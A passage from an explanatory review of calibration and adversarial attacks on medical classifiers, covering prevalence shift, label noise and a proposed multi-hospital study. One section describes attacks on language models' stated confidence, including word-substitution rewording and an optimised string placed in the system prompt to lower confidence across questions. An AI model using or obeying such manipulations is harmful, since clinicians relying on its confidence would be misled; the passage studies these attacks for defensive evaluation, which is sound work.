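When a disease is rare, a model's ECE can stay low even if an attack makes it miss every ill patient. Suppose a model screens 2,000 patients, of whom 40 are ill. It gives 50 patients a risk of 80%, including all 40 who are ill, and gives the other 1,950 a risk close to zero, so its ECE is close to zero. An attack then lowers the risk of every ill patient to almost zero. The model now misses all 40, but its ECE is only 0.024, which is better than the best average in THUNDER. ECE stays low because it averages over all patients, including the 1,950 healthy ones with correct scores. Evaluators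 therefore need to look at the ill patients separately, for example by counting how many fall below the treatment threshold.

Medical images can also show several diseases at once. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 studies of attacks on chest X-ray classifiers. Nine used a simple two-class task, and all 16 used a single dataset. The review lists measures including accuracy, AUROC and attack success, but none for calibration.

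A model for several diseases usually gives each one its own probability, and these don't have to add up to one. A patient might have a 70% risk of fluid around the lung and a 60% risk of pneumonia. Top-label calibration doesn't apply because the model has no single predicted class. Instead of ordinary accuracy, Ghamizi and colleagues count how many of the model's $k$ most probable diseases are also among the experts' $k$ most probable. Each disease needs its own calibration curve, so the 18 diseases in their experiments would need 18 curves. An attack could distort one curve and leave the rest intact.

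The labels may be wrong. Ghamizi and colleagues cite a study in which 32% of interpretations of abnormal chest radiographs contained errors. CheXpert, a large public set of radiographs, has a separate label for uncertain findings. If 10% of the labels in a two-class test were wrong, a model that was always right and always 99% confident would appear to have 90% accuracy and an ECE of 0.09. Part of any measured ECE may therefore come from label errors. Comparing the same patients before and after an attack reduces this problem, but only if the label errors are unrelated to how easily an image can be attacked.

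### Miscalibration without an attacker

Even without an attack, a model can be miscalibrated in opposite directions for two groups of patients. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied classifiers that detect pneumothorax. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so radiographs with a drain show the disease more often. A network can learn to look for the tube, a cue researchers call a shortcut, instead of the collapsed lung.

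In Kina and Petersen's training data, 75% of the images with pneumothorax showed a drain, and 75% of the images without pneumothorax showed no drain. On test images where pneumothorax was equally common with and without a drain, one classifier's predicted risks were too high for patients with a drain and too low for those without.

Kina and Petersen call the model's predicted risk overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. But when the predicted risk is too low for a patient without a drain, the model is too confident that there is no pneumothorax. This error is arguably the more dangerous one, since the patient may have an untreated pneumothorax.

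They explain the pattern by prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Ordinary training tends to calibrate a model separately for each group, using that group's prevalence in the training data. If the prevalence changes from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$ but the disease looks the same, a correct risk $r$ becomes

$$f(r) = \frac{\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}\, r}{\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}\, r + \frac{1-\pi^*}{1-\pi}\,(1-r)}$$

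Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of patients with and without pneumothorax. The prevalence is then 75% among patients with a drain and 25% among those without one. If a radiograph gives no other evidence, the model will predict a probability of 75% for a patient with a drain and 25% for a patient without one. On test data with a prevalence of 50% in both groups, the formula changes both predictions to 50%.

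Kina and Petersen corrected this by recalibrating each group separately to the same prevalence. They tested one network on images where the shortcut is misleading, which show either a pneumothorax without a drain or a drain without a pneumothorax. Recalibration raised the AUROC on these images from 0.23 to 0.73. On images where the shortcut helps, recalibration lowered the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73 because the drain no longer improved the network's predictions.

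The results come from a test set of only 100 images, and the software needs a record of whether each new patient has a drain. A single temperature for all patients could not have made this correction, because one group's risks had to go down and the other's had to go up. Overall figures can also hide such patterns. The QUMPHY project compared eight ways of estimating uncertainty in models for atrial fibrillation and blood pressure, and found that local calibration checks revealed behaviour that overall measures missed.

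The formula also applies when a model moves to another hospital. Suppose 5% of patients had the disease at the hospital where developers calibrated the model, and 10% have it at the new one. Patients at the new hospital with a predicted risk of 8% have a real risk of 15.5%. This is almost the same error as in the earlier example, where an attacker lowered a correct risk of 15% to 8% and patients lost their treatment, but here it affects every patient with that score.

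In *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, Hekler, Brinker and Buettner (2023) trained networks on images from Vienna, Queensland and Barcelona to tell melanoma from harmless moles, then tested them on images from New York and Sydney. Half of the lesions in their recalibration data were melanomas, compared with 26% of those from New York. By the formula, this difference alone would mean that only 76% of the New York lesions with a predicted risk of 90% were melanomas. Differences between hospitals' cameras and image processing could add to the error.

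They point out that networks typically remain highly overconfident after such a move, even if developers have recalibrated them. Their method averages a network's raw outputs over the original image and four slightly altered copies before recalibration. They report that this consistently improved calibration on shifted data. But on skin images from the original hospitals, it raised the ECE after temperature scaling from 2.7% to 3.3%, although it improved the Brier score. They did not test the method against attacks.

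### Language models that state their confidence

A language model can state its confidence as part of an answer, such as "B, 80%". The model generates this number as text, so it may not match the network's internal probabilities. Users and attackers can obtain the number even when the developer keeps those probabilities secret.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked these statements on three sets of questions, including MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The attacker looks for a reworded question $\hat X$ that lowers the stated confidence $C$ but keeps its similarity to the original $X$ above a limit $\tau$:

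$$\min_{\hat X}\; C(\hat X) \quad \text{with} \quad \text{Sim}(X, \hat X) > \tau$$

One version of the attack adapts TextFooler, the method that replaced words in the film reviews, so that it ranks words by how much they affect the stated confidence. A similar version also adds typos.

Another version searches for a string of words that lowers the model's confidence on many questions. It starts with random strings drawn from a list of about 2,000 words related to uncertainty, keeps those that lower confidence the most, and repeatedly combines and alters them. The attacker adds the final string to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. A single break-in could affect the confidence reported for every later patient, even if nobody tampered with the patients' data.

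The attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30% and changed many answers, including up to 100% of those that had been right. Both figures are the largest across several models, attacks and subjects, so the typical effect on medical questions could be much smaller. Most of the common defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or made matters worse.

The study mainly measured changes in confidence and in answers, not calibration. If a model was 90% confident but right only 65% of the time, an attack that lowered its confidence to 70% without changing any answers would improve its calibration. If the attack also made half of the right answers wrong, the model would still be badly overconfident. Obadinma and Zhu also tested only attacks that lower confidence, while an attacker who wanted a doctor to accept a wrong answer would try to raise it. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two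 versions of Llama 3, and developers have since released several generations of models.

Ordinary differences in language can also change a diagnosis. Gabriel and Yusuf wrote 20 patient cases in standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and English influenced by Yoruba. NatLAS, a language model designed for Nigerian languages, diagnosed 85% of the cases correctly in standard English but only 55% in Pidgin. Llama 3.1 fell from 80% to 65%. These are differences of only six and three cases, so they are rough estimates. The researchers asked only for a diagnosis, so it is unknown whether the models would have reported lower confidence in Pidgin. If confidence stayed the same, patients who speak Pidgin would get less accurate answers with no warning.

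### Whether anyone would attack a health classifier

In a 2019 article, Finlayson and colleagues argued that attackers could have financial motives. Eniolade gives two hypothetical examples: a fraudulent insurance claim might succeed if a model scored its risk as low, and an altered scan might get past an automated screening flag.

An attacker with such a motive would want one particular decision, so they would try to push a patient's predicted risk past a threshold. They would have little reason to make a hospital's scores as miscalibrated as possible. The maximum miscalibration attack is therefore more useful as a stress test than as a prediction of what a criminal would do.

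Ghamizi and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume an attacker has a particular hospital's model and data, yet only five of the 16 studies they reviewed tested an attacker with less than full access. Gabriel and Yusuf concede that their white-box attack may overestimate the real risk. Someone who can alter a scan on its way to the classifier could often swap the scan or edit the report instead, which takes less skill.

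These objections are reasonable, but they have weakened in one respect because developers have released many pathology foundation models. If a hospital adds a small classifier to a public model, an attacker can download most of the network and use it to build the attack. Finlayson and colleagues' black-box attack already used a substitute model. An invisible perturbation also has an advantage over a swapped scan, since an auditor who looks at the image will see the right patient and nothing unusual.

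Gabriel and Yusuf argue that hospitals may already be in danger without an attacker, because image compression and differences between scanners change pixels by as much as their attack did. But the size of a change matters much less than its direction. In the earlier weighted-sum example, the attacker's changes moved the sum by about 590 times the average weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would usually move it by only about 1.5 times a typical weight. Scanner differences are not purely random, but showing that they do similar damage would require a test with natural artefacts.

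Ordinary shift is nevertheless a more likely cause of miscalibration than attacks in most hospitals because it affects many more patients. Suppose a hospital processes 100,000 images and an attacker alters one in 10,000. Even if every attack reversed a treatment decision, there would be 10 wrong decisions, while a change in prevalence that reversed 1% of decisions would cause 1,000. A hospital that finds its scores are wrong should look first at its patient mix, scanners and subgroups.

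Attacks this rare would also be hard to discover. Ten wrong results among 100,000 would look like ordinary errors, so a lack of reported incidents would be only weak evidence that no attacks had happened.

### A study to compare attacks with ordinary shift

Researchers could measure both problems on the same patients by developing a defended and an undefended version of one classifier at one hospital, then testing both versions at four other hospitals with different prevalences and scanners.

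1. At each hospital, measure the calibration of predicted risk on clean images, before and after recalibration with local data. Report the results separately for important subgroups, such as patients with and without a chest drain.
2. Attack the same images, first using only public models and data, and then with full access to the classifier. Include attacks that push risks past the treatment threshold as well as attacks on calibration.
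3. Have several experts label each image independently, so that their disagreements are part of the results.
4. Count the treatment decisions that change because of the move between hospitals, because of the attack, and because of both together.

The last count would show whether local recalibration makes a model easier or harder to attack, and whether a defence that works at the original hospital still works elsewhere.

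The study would have to be large. The suggested minimum for each calibration curve is 200 patients with the disease. If 2% of patients have the disease, each curve would need 10,000 patients, and separate curves for two subgroups at each of five hospitals would need 100,000 in total. Researchers could reduce the number by including a larger share of patients with the disease and then weighting the results to match the real prevalence.

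The hospitals would also need to estimate how often attacks happen. They could store a digital fingerprint of each image at the scanner and compare it with the image that reaches the classifier. If 100,000 comparisons revealed no unexplained changes, the rate of tampering between those two points would be below about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. The check would miss an attacker who controlled the scanner. The hospitals could then multiply the estimated attack rate by the share of attacks that reverse a decision, and compare the result with the share of decisions that ordinary shift reverses.
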